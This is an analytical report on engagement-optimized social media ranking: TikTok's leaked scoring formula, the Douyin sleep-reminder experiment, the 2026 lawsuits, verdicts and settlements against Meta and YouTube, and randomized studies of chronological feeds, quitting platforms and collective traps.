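In December 2021 the New York Times reported on an internal document, "TikTok Algo 101", that engineers had written to explain the ranking to non-technical colleagues. The person who leaked it was worried that the app pushed sad videos that could lead to self-harm. TikTok confirmed that the document was genuine. It gives a simplified formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

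Each V (for "value") is a weight, and E(playtime) is the expected viewing time. Since videos start automatically, "play" presumably means watching for longer than some minimum time. The table shows scores for two videos, using invented predictions and values.

| Term | Value | Recipe: prediction | Recipe: score | Cliffhanger: prediction | Cliffhanger: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
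| Comment | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Playtime | 0.1 per second | 12 seconds | 1.20 | 24 seconds | 2.40 |
| Play | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 2.04 | | 3.04 |

The cliffhanger scores much higher, although the user is more than three times as likely to like the recipe. The recipe would score higher only if TikTok cut the value of a second of playtime to about a sixth of its original level.

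According to the document, TikTok optimized for retention and time spent to reach its ultimate goal of more daily users. The formula is the same kind of weighted sum that Facebook and X use. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the method traditional and attributed TikTok's advantage to its huge volume of data and to users who were willing to watch whatever it recommended.

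### A change to one recommendation in 400

An experiment on the Chinese app shows how much a very small change in ranking can affect use. In 2022 the company ran a campaign against late-night viewing, in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling people it was time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker raised these videos' scores slightly for a randomly chosen 10 percent of users, until each had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

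| | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | About +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear effect |
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | About +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect, even though it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a user received in a day, and closer to one in 3,200 over its eight days. Only about 18 percent of the group with the bonus received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

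If the whole effect came from the extra people who saw a reminder, their total use must have risen by 13.5 percent of the average user's total use, and their night use by 93 percent of the average user's night use. The 93 percent figure exaggerates the change in their habits because everyone who received the bonus was already on the app after 1 a.m., while the average includes the third of users who never opened it at night that week.

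Luo and colleagues think the ranker learned from the campaign. It had previously shown some users little celebrity content, so it had little data on whether they liked it. Their reactions to the reminders provided that data, and the system began recommending more videos in related categories. The share of games and anime videos rose, while the share of videos about books and current affairs fell. The increase in use outlasted the bonus, as expected if the ranker had changed. Live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, gained no viewing time.

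Random assignment makes the increase in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain. Games rose from only 3.92 percent of recommendations to about 4.07 percent, which is less than one extra video a day, though the change was probably larger for people who saw a reminder. People also played a larger share of the videos the app recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign of better matching, but seeing a favourite celebrity might also have put people in the mood to watch more.

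They describe the result as the ranker correcting its estimate of what users prefer. That treats watching as evidence of preference, but the experiment didn't measure sleep or ask people whether they were glad they had stayed up. The company considered this viewing unhealthy enough to campaign against it. It could have called the campaign a success if it had checked only whether people received and watched the reminders.

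### Internal documents on habits and time spent

Lawsuits have made public some of what platforms knew about heavy use. The documents are genuine, but lawyers chose them from much larger collections to support their cases. The table lists the main documents, with each company's reply.

| Document | What it recorded | Who selected it | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok research, quoted in an October 2024 complaint | People form a habit after 260 videos | Kentucky's attorney general | The complaint takes outdated documents out of context |
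| TikTok test of its time-limit tool, same complaint | Teenagers' daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107 | Kentucky's attorney general | Same reply; TikTok says it introduced its safety features voluntarily |
| Mark Zuckerberg's emails, 2014 and 2015 | Aims to raise time spent by double-digit percentages | Plaintiff's lawyers, Los Angeles, 2026 | Meta has since changed its approach |
| Instagram "milestones", 2022 | Daily use to rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026 | Plaintiff's lawyers, Los Angeles, 2026 | These were a way to gauge progress, not targets for staff |
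| Meta's Project MYST, a survey of teenagers and parents | Parental supervision had little association with teenagers' control over their use | Plaintiff's lawyers, Los Angeles, 2026 | It asked whether teenagers felt they used social media too much, not whether they were addicted |
| YouTube's goal of a billion hours a day, 2012 | Growth in total watch time | Plaintiff's lawyers, Los Angeles, 2026 | The aim was to give viewers value, not to addict them |

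Kentucky had blacked out the TikTok passages, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found they could copy the text underneath. The complaint added, in the state's own words, that a user could become addicted in under 35 minutes. The state calculated this by assuming that each of 260 videos lasted eight seconds (260 × 8 = 2,080 seconds). At 16 seconds a video, the average on the Chinese app, it would take 69 minutes. Even a sharp rise in retention after 260 videos would not prove that watching them creates a habit, because people who dislike the app leave before they get that far.

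TikTok's time-limit tool, which by default prompted teenagers after an hour of use, reduced their average use by 1.4 percent. This is good evidence that the tool barely worked, but it doesn't establish why. Some teenagers may have wanted to stop but found the prompt too easy to dismiss, while others may have been happy to continue. According to the complaint, TikTok planned to judge the tool partly by whether media coverage improved public trust in the company, and a project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal.

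The documents about time-spent goals are weaker evidence of compulsive use. A company that makes a better app will also expect people to use it more, so a target of 46 minutes is consistent with either compulsive use or a better app. The documents are more useful for checking executives' public statements. Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that Meta did not give its Instagram team goals for maximizing time, and in court he denied that the earlier emails made this inaccurate.

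Lawyers for the states raised a similar question at a later trial. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, they accused Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that encouraged teenagers to close the app, although few used it. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that the company was obsessed with user numbers and that its own studies found young people were exposed to harmful experiences much more than it had acknowledged. Meta denied the states' allegations.

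### The verdicts of March 2026

Juries in two states ruled against Meta on consecutive days. In New Mexico, the state argued that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms, including the risk of child sexual exploitation. On 24 March the jury found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total, as PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports.

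Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury. In August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to provide another $567 million for measures to reduce the harm. He also ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund* quotes his finding that the platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. Meta said it would appeal, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*.

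The Los Angeles case dealt more directly with compulsive use. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, but both settled before the trial, according to the privacy group EPIC. On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Good Morning America reported that ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two sided with the companies.

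Meta's lawyers argued that the plaintiff's problems came from a troubled family life. YouTube's lawyers said she had watched Shorts for an average of about one minute a day. The jury could still hold YouTube responsible because the case covered the whole service. But if that figure is right, the verdict against YouTube is poor evidence about short video.

On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied the companies a new trial. They had argued that Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, barred the claims. She answered that the law does not cover the companies' own design choices, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* reports that both companies said they would appeal, and the Associated Press'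 *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta had done so by 10 July. A higher court could still overturn the award.

### Settlements in the later trials

The states' federal trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement, which the judge approved within hours. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. CyberInsider puts the minimum at $12.1 billion, and the rest depends on whether competitors accept similar rules. Meta's net profit in the previous quarter was about $16 billion.

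The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) reports that the settlement will give users under 18 a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also stop sending them notifications at night and during school hours, and offer them a feed that isn't personalized. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that the two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined, with compulsory pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes.

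A critic quoted by Techopedia objected that infinite scroll, autoplay and the recommendation algorithms largely remain. That is a fair description of the feed most teenagers will see, since the non-personalized feed is opt-in. But if the harm comes mainly from hours of use, a time limit reduces the harm from any of these features, and teenagers cannot dismiss this limit as easily as TikTok's prompt.

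Like other prompts to take a break, the compulsory pauses could help show how much of this use is impulsive. An independent auditor will assess how well the measures work, and Meta has agreed to give data from consenting users to a new research foundation. But those users may not be typical, and introducing the pauses for everybody at once would leave no control group.

The second Los Angeles trial, over two teenagers' claims of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, also ended without a verdict. TikTok and YouTube had already settled. Meta settled with both plaintiffs in October, according to CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that Snap settled with them on 2 November, after jury selection had begun. Settlements can reflect the cost and risk of a trial as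 much as the strength of the evidence, so these do not establish what caused the teenagers' illnesses. Thousands of other cases remain.

### The European Commission's case against TikTok

European law lets regulators act on a platform's design without proving that it injured a particular person. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized recommender. It also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

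The Commission considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss, which fits the test results in the Kentucky complaint. The Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks and changing the recommender. TikTok called the findings false and without merit. The findings are preliminary, so TikTok can reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

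### Whether compulsive use is an addiction

Psychiatrists disagree on whether heavy social media use can be an addiction. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, recognizes gambling as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization's ICD-11 also includes gaming, but neither lists social media. Researchers who favour the term point to people who repeatedly fail to cut down, feel distressed when they can't use an app, and keep using it even though it damages their sleep or schoolwork. The psychiatrist Anna Lembke, who testified for K.G.M., takes this view. The lack of a diagnosis doesn't refute this view, since manuals change slowly and gaming disorder is a recent addition.

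Critics of the term "addiction" argue that it confuses addiction with habit. Someone can open an app dozens of times a day without thinking, yet stop easily when there is a reason to. *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (Anderson and Wood, 2025) found that 18 percent of a sample of American Instagram users felt at least somewhat addicted, but only 2 percent had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. It also found that encouraging people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it. In court, Mosseri similarly distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use", though he had an obvious interest in the milder term.

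Estimates of problematic use also depend heavily on the definition. Facebook researchers Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019) found that 3.1 percent of American users reported both serious problems in their lives because of Facebook and difficulty controlling their use. An internal Facebook study that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 estimated that about one in eight users had compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. At the lower rate, a service with a billion users would have 31 million problematic users.

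The dispute matters for treatment and for what a company may fairly say in public, but for judging a ranker it is more useful to know how much of their use people would prefer to avoid. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a feed can keep people watching past the point where they benefit, even if none of them has an illness. Experiments in which people limit their own use or quit for a while measure this unwanted use more directly than a diagnosis would.

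### What a verdict can establish about ranking

The jurors in Los Angeles found that YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", that it failed to warn users of a danger, and that each failure was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. A substantial factor need not be the only cause or the largest. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube has seven questions, none of which mentions addiction, ranking or any particular feature, so the jurors did not have to decide whether K.G.M. was addicted. The verdict concerns one person, and a civil jury decides what is more likely than not, which is a lower standard than scientists usually require.

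OpenClassActions' *Meta, YouTube Denied New Trial After $6M Addiction Verdict* (2026) lists recommendations among the features the jury could consider, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. One juror could have blamed the ranking and another the notifications, and both would have answered "yes". The judge also told jurors not to consider content. That instruction is much easier to apply to endless scrolling, which works the same way whatever the videos contain, than to a ranker, whose only function is to choose content.

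New Mexico's lawyers criticized the ranking directly. One told the court that the algorithms' output "is meant to be engagement and time spent for kids", according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. But the penalties were for unfair practices, and the later ruling also covered sexual exploitation, so neither amount measures the harm ranking caused.

A platform could measure the separate effects of ranking and endless scrolling by randomly assigning users to a ranked or a chronological feed, each with or without endless scrolling. The effects might not be additive. Suppose, for illustration, that ranking alone adds 10 minutes of use a day and endless scrolling alone adds 5, but together they add 30 because people scroll further when the next video is good. Half of the extra time then comes from the combination and cannot be attributed to either feature alone.

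The sleep-reminder experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of ranking. Both groups had the same autoplay and endless feed, and the company changed only the scores of a few videos for one group. The experiment is therefore better evidence than either verdict that ranking alone can keep people on an app at night. However, it measured hours of use and not whether anyone was harmed, which the juries had to decide.

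## What experiments show about users' wellbeing

Some researchers also ask people how they feel and what they would give up to keep an app, because extra hours on it don't prove that anyone is worse off. Their experiments measure three things. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one measures the effect of ranking. Paying people to leave a platform measures the effect of everything on it, including friends' news, adverts and the time it takes up. Offering people money to leave and seeing whether they accept, or asking what they would pay for everyone to leave, measures what they would choose. The results can differ, since someone might be happier without Instagram even if its ranking did no harm, and might still refuse to leave while their friends are on it.

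### Turning ranking off

People spent less time on Facebook in the chronological-feed experiments of 2018 and 2020. The 2020 experiment also covered Instagram, where time fell by 10 percent. Twitter has kept a holdout group on a chronological feed since 2016. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 paper that found these users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users. The share of posts that Twitter classed as "marginally abusive" was about 8 percent higher in their feeds. None of these figures measures wellbeing, since people who see fewer posts may have lost interest in Twitter or may have gained free time.

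The 2020 experiment also measured political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds from late September to late December, around the US presidential election. These users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram, and a smaller amount of uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. These political results do not rule out an effect of ranking on mood.

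Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy news made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had changed the ranked feed halfway through the experiment. After the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Using a different Meta dataset, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 percent from 3 November. Readers could therefore wrongly credit Facebook's ordinary ranking with all of the difference between the two feeds.

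The measures were in force for a little over half of the experiment. If they cut the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24 percent during that time and did not affect the chronological feed, the difference without them would have been roughly 32 percent, so most of it would remain. But the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and if false claims surged after the election, the measures may have reduced untrustworthy content by more than 24 percent.

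The original researchers replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time. They added that their paper had said another ranking might give different results, and that their overall conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the measures. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, the project's independent observer said that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that conditions have changed again since Meta ended its US fact-checking in April 2025.

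### Turning ranking on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested switching between X's ranked and chronological feeds in both directions. The researchers worked without the company's help, using the setting that lets people choose their feed. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed but stayed there.

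| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of turning ranking on were all statistically significant, but none of the effects of turning it off were. A small sample can't explain the lack of significant effects, because the comparison for turning ranking off included three times as many people.

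Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in whom people follow. The ranked feed showed users posts from conservative activists, and some users followed them, so those accounts then appeared in the chronological feed too. After seven weeks of ranking, people's chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns ranking off after years of using it therefore still sees many of the accounts it led them to follow. Messing, a researcher at New York University, noted in a letter to *Science* that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups may also shape people's networks, and switching to a chronological feed doesn't change those networks.

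People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and better educated on average, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may differ in ways the survey missed, such as how much they want to control what they read. The result comes from one platform in one summer, and X's ranking has changed a great deal since.

Gauthier's team also asked about life satisfaction and happiness, and found no significant effect from turning ranking on or off. The data rule out an average improvement of more than about 0.03 standard deviations for people who turned ranking off, but the margin of error is wider for people who turned it on and includes a worsening of up to about 0.10. This does not contradict Milli's audit, which found that Twitter's ranked posts made readers angrier, because a person can be angry at a post without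 becoming less satisfied with life.

### Leaving the platform

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on leaving a platform, run during the same 2020 election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered $150 to a random 27 percent to stay away for six weeks. They paid the rest $25 to stay away for the first week only, so that everyone knew they were in a study about quitting. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

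Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested. An improvement of 0.060 would move an average user above 52.4 percent of people. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the Facebook effect.

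Seven earlier and much smaller experiments had found an average improvement of 0.11, with estimates ranging from 0.02 to 0.47. One was a 2018 study by two of the same researchers, which also found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In the 2020 study, leaving had little or no effect on people's political views, according to *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024).

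Phone records from some participants help explain the small effects on mood. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day in its app but only nine fewer minutes on their phones. People who left Instagram spent the 20 minutes a day they freed in other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with whatever people opened instead, such as TikTok, YouTube or a web browser. If all ranked feeds lowered mood by the same amount, the experiment would not detect the harm when people switched from one to another.

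A platform can also do harm without ranking. Allcott and colleagues cite research on Facebook's spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005, which found that the site's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a ranked feed can't have been the cause. Students may have been comparing themselves with one another's profiles. So even a convincing estimate of harm from a whole platform is weak evidence that its ranking is harmful.

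### What people would choose

People often use social media more than they intend to. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated in 2022 that poor self-control causes 31 percent of social media use, which would be about 37 unwanted minutes a day for someone who uses it for two hours. They paid some people to cut back for a while, and those people kept using social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. They also let people set limits on their own future screen time, which someone with perfect self-control would not need. Many people set limits and used their phones less as a result. The 31 percent estimate comes from fitting an economic model to these results, so it depends on the model's assumptions. It also does not separate the effect of ranking from the effects of friends, notifications or boredom.

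Even people with perfect self-control can use an app they wish did not exist, because everyone they know uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students in 2023. They asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users how much money they would need to leave the app for four weeks. Then they asked how much the students would need if all the other participants at their university had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, for every participant, including themselves, to leave.

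| Average answer | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

The payment someone needs to leave alone depends on how bad it is to be left out:

value of having an account = value of the app existing − value of being left out

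For TikTok, this gives 55 = −24 − (−79). Compared with having no TikTok on campus, the average user is $24 worse off with an account and would be $79 worse off as the only one without it. It therefore makes sense for each student to open an account, though on average they would prefer that nobody had one. For Instagram, being left out costs $53. Students wanted to keep map apps, so a general dislike of phone apps does not explain the answers.

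The evidence of a trap is weaker for Instagram. Fewer than half of its users would rather everyone left, and the median user would have needed $10 to agree to that. However, the estimated share of users in a trap depends on how researchers ask. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when asked directly, only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, compared with the 60 percent in the table. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57 percent.

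Only about half of the users invited were willing to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without the platform, so combining the two groups would lower the figure from 57 percent to about 47. The mass departure also never took place. The researchers had said they would carry it out if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, but no university came close enough. Participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of it happening at about 45 percent, and those who thought it more likely were more in favor of everyone leaving.

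These results matter for platforms that treat retention as evidence of value, because retention data would not distinguish a student who opens TikTok every day to avoid being left out from one who loves it. But students would face the same pressure with a chronological feed as long as their friends kept posting there, so the results do not establish that ranking makes anyone worse off.

### Which experiments could detect a harm from ranking

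Some of these designs could not isolate a harm from ranking however many people took part, and others could detect only certain kinds.

| Design | Harm from ranking it could detect | Harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Move existing users to a chronological feed for a few weeks | Harm that fades soon after ranking stops | Harm that lasts through habits, opinions or followed accounts |
| Move chronological users to a ranked feed for a few weeks | Harm that begins quickly | Harm that takes years to build up |
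| Pay individuals to leave the platform | None, because everything else on the platform goes too | All of it |
| Ask what people would pay for everyone to leave | None, for the same reason | All of it |
| Give new users an engagement-only, current or chronological feed for years | Harm to the reader, including harm that quality signals now prevent | Harm that reaches everyone through other people's posts |
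| Give whole schools or towns different feeds for years | Harm to readers and harm that spreads between friends | Harm that spreads nationwide |

The chronological-feed experiments also tested rankers that platforms had already corrected. Suppose that ranking by engagement alone lowered people's mood by 0.05 standard deviations and that demoting clickbait and abuse restored 0.04. An experiment would then find a harm of 0.01, and researchers might report that ranking has no effect, even though the corrections had removed most of the harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms usually keep some quality filters and rules about variety in chronological feeds too. Facebook's long test of a feed with fewer quality signals came closer to testing ranking by engagement alone, but the published results cover users' activity, not their mood.

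Experiments that assign feeds to individual users also miss effects that ranking has on everybody. If ranking keeps a teenager's friends indoors, the teenager will have nobody to go out with, whichever feed the experiment assigns. Assigning feeds to whole schools or towns would capture more of these effects, but researchers would need many schools or towns to separate the effect of the feed from local differences.

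Most studies are also too small. Leaving Facebook altogether improved mood by 0.060, so a reasonable guess for ranking alone might be half of that, or 0.03. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5 percent threshold, an experiment would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² = 17,400

people in each group, or fewer if it adjusted for how they felt beforehand. The comparison for turning ranking on at X had about 1,200 people in total. Participants at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that ranking changes can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom affect wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to measure. A large platform could easily enrol 17,400 people in each group and survey them for a year.

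Short experiments on individuals can still detect effects when they make a targeted change. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study that raised or lowered the ranking of posts hostile to political opponents or to democracy in people's X feeds, and found that this changed how they felt about the other side. Replacing the whole ranking alters many things at once, and their effects on mood may cancel out.

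### Small averages and large effects on a few

An average effect of 0.060 standard deviations could mean that leaving Facebook helps everyone very slightly, or that it helps a few people a great deal. Facebook's own research estimated that one in eight users has compulsive use. If only those users benefited, each would need to improve by 0.48 standard deviations to produce the same average, which is more than the typical benefit of psychological treatment. If only the 3.1 percent in the research's stricter estimate benefited, each would need to improve by 1.9, which is implausibly large. The average could also be 0.06 if some users got worse, for example if a fifth improved by 0.5 and the rest declined by 0.05.

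The 2020 study offers limited evidence on which of these is closest. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 after leaving Instagram, while the estimates for other groups were less than half as large. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The benefits were not significantly larger for heavy users or for people who had felt worse at the start, although the 2018 experiment had found larger benefits for unhappy people. These comparisons would miss a vulnerable minority spread across the groups.

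Researchers can't observe the same person both leaving and staying, so they can't identify which individuals benefited. They can compare how many people in each group gave extreme answers, such as feeling depressed "all of the time". The study enrolled only users willing to give up the platform for $25 a week, so it excluded anyone who found the app too hard to leave at that price, including some of the people most important to this comparison. Fewer than one in a hundred of those invited completed the study.

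## Whether the gap grows as ranking gets stronger

Testing whether the gap between engagement and value grows as rankers improve requires comparing weaker and stronger rankers optimized for the same goal, and asking users what they thought of the results. Experiments that turn ranking on or off can't test this because they compare one ranker with none. Platforms have published a lot about how much their rankers have grown and how much engagement rose as a result, but very little about what users thought.

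### How much stronger rankers have become

Optimization strength depends on the quality of the predictions, the number of candidates and the share of the feed that the ranker controls. Let r be the correlation between predicted and actual engagement, m the expected highest of n standard draws (3.24 for 1,000 candidates), and s the share of the feed that the ranker fills. If engagement follows a bell curve and the rest of the feed is effectively random, then

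strength = s × r × m

is the number of standard deviations by which the average post in the feed beats a random post on engagement. Suppose a ranker fills half the feed, picks each post from 1,000 candidates and has an r of 0.3. Its strength is 0.49. Giving it ten times as many candidates raises this only to 0.58, while improving r to 0.4 raises it to 0.65 and letting it fill the whole feed raises it to 0.97.

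Outsiders seldom know r, so they usually use the model's size instead. According to *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (2022), Facebook's recommendation models grew 20-fold in parameters between 2019 and 2021, while their training data grew only 2.4-fold. But more than 90 percent of the parameters in such models typically belong to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent particular users, posts and other categories. A model can therefore grow a great deal just by representing more of them.

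How much a model improves with scale also depends on its design. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that older designs stopped improving at around 200 billion parameters, while Meta's HSTU, which treats a person's past actions as a sequence to continue, kept improving up to 1.5 trillion. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes HSTU's successor, which has 18 layers and processes up to 16,000 of a user's past actions. Meta uses it to serve billions of people, and its predictions keep improving with more computing power.

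The search for candidates has also improved. In *TransRetrieval* (2026), the smallest version of a model that picks 2,000 candidates found 46.4 percent of the items users later interacted with, and the largest found 65.7 percent. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), its finance chief, Susan Li, said a language model now analyses every public post and reel on Instagram. More than half of the content that Instagram recommends in its main feed is less than a day old, over twice the share a year earlier. Mark Zuckerberg expects AI-made images and videos to add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to the pool of candidates.

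Some kinds of prediction may be close to their limit. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026), a Netflix paper, scores models by how high they rank the right title, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. For near-term engagement, the fitted curve levels off at 0.604 as models get larger. The best score so far is already close to that, so larger models alone would add little. Small improvements can still matter, since *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a 0.1 percent cut in prediction error typically improves a platform's main metrics by more than 0.5 percent.

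Tests confirm that better rankers raise engagement. The table uses results from three sources: Ding and colleagues; *RankMixer* (2025), which describes a larger ranker at Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart; and *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), a study of Netflix.

| Change | Viewing or engagement | Broader measure |
|---|---|---|
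| Larger feed ranker at Douyin | Time in the app +1% | Active days +0.3% |
| New ranker at Meta | Consumption and engagement +4% to +8% | Top-line metrics +0.217% |
| 60 days of improvements at Netflix | Hours viewed +0.37% | Days with a play +0.21% |

The first column rose more than the second every time. This is weak evidence that stronger rankers are better at prolonging visits than at giving people reasons to return, because anyone who already opens Douyin every day can't add another active day but can still watch for longer. *TokenMixer-Large* (2026) reports on even larger rankers at Douyin, with up to 7 billion parameters, but measures their success in sales and advertising.

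Meta also credits its ranking with growth over whole quarters. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Zuckerberg attributed increases in time spent of 5 percent on Facebook and 6 percent on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025 to better recommendations. Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) credits better recommendations with another 5 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Threads. By mid-2026, time on Instagram was growing by more than 10 percent a year. Earnings calls don't describe the control groups, if any, behind such figures.

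Meta's largest single ranking improvement for Reels raised Instagram sessions by 0.15 percent, with particularly strong gains in reshares and time spent. Li called these "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". That assumes engagement still tracks value under a stronger ranker, which is the point in dispute. Reshares had also been a poor sign of quality on Facebook.

### Falling value at the top of the feed

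Facebook's internal studies provide the best-known evidence that value falls as engagement rises. One analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality, and another found that posts with wide reach were more likely to be considered "bad for the world". According to Cunningham and colleagues, the link with reach was clearest in the top 1 to 2 percent of posts, which users were also less likely to call "good for the world".

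Neither analysis compared two rankers. The argument from them is that a stronger ranker selects higher-scoring posts, so if quality declines towards the top of the scale, it will show worse posts. Heavy-tailed errors would also produce the pattern in the top 1 to 2 percent, because their effect is greatest among the highest scores.

The result on reach has other possible explanations. Unless people reshare it, a family photo can reach only its owner's friends, so the posts with the widest reach probably include far more news, politics and viral material than ordinary posts do. The comparison may be partly between kinds of post. A ranker also selects posts by how likely each person is to engage with them rather than by their total reach, so many people will be shown the family photo. And people can enjoy a post they consider bad for the world.

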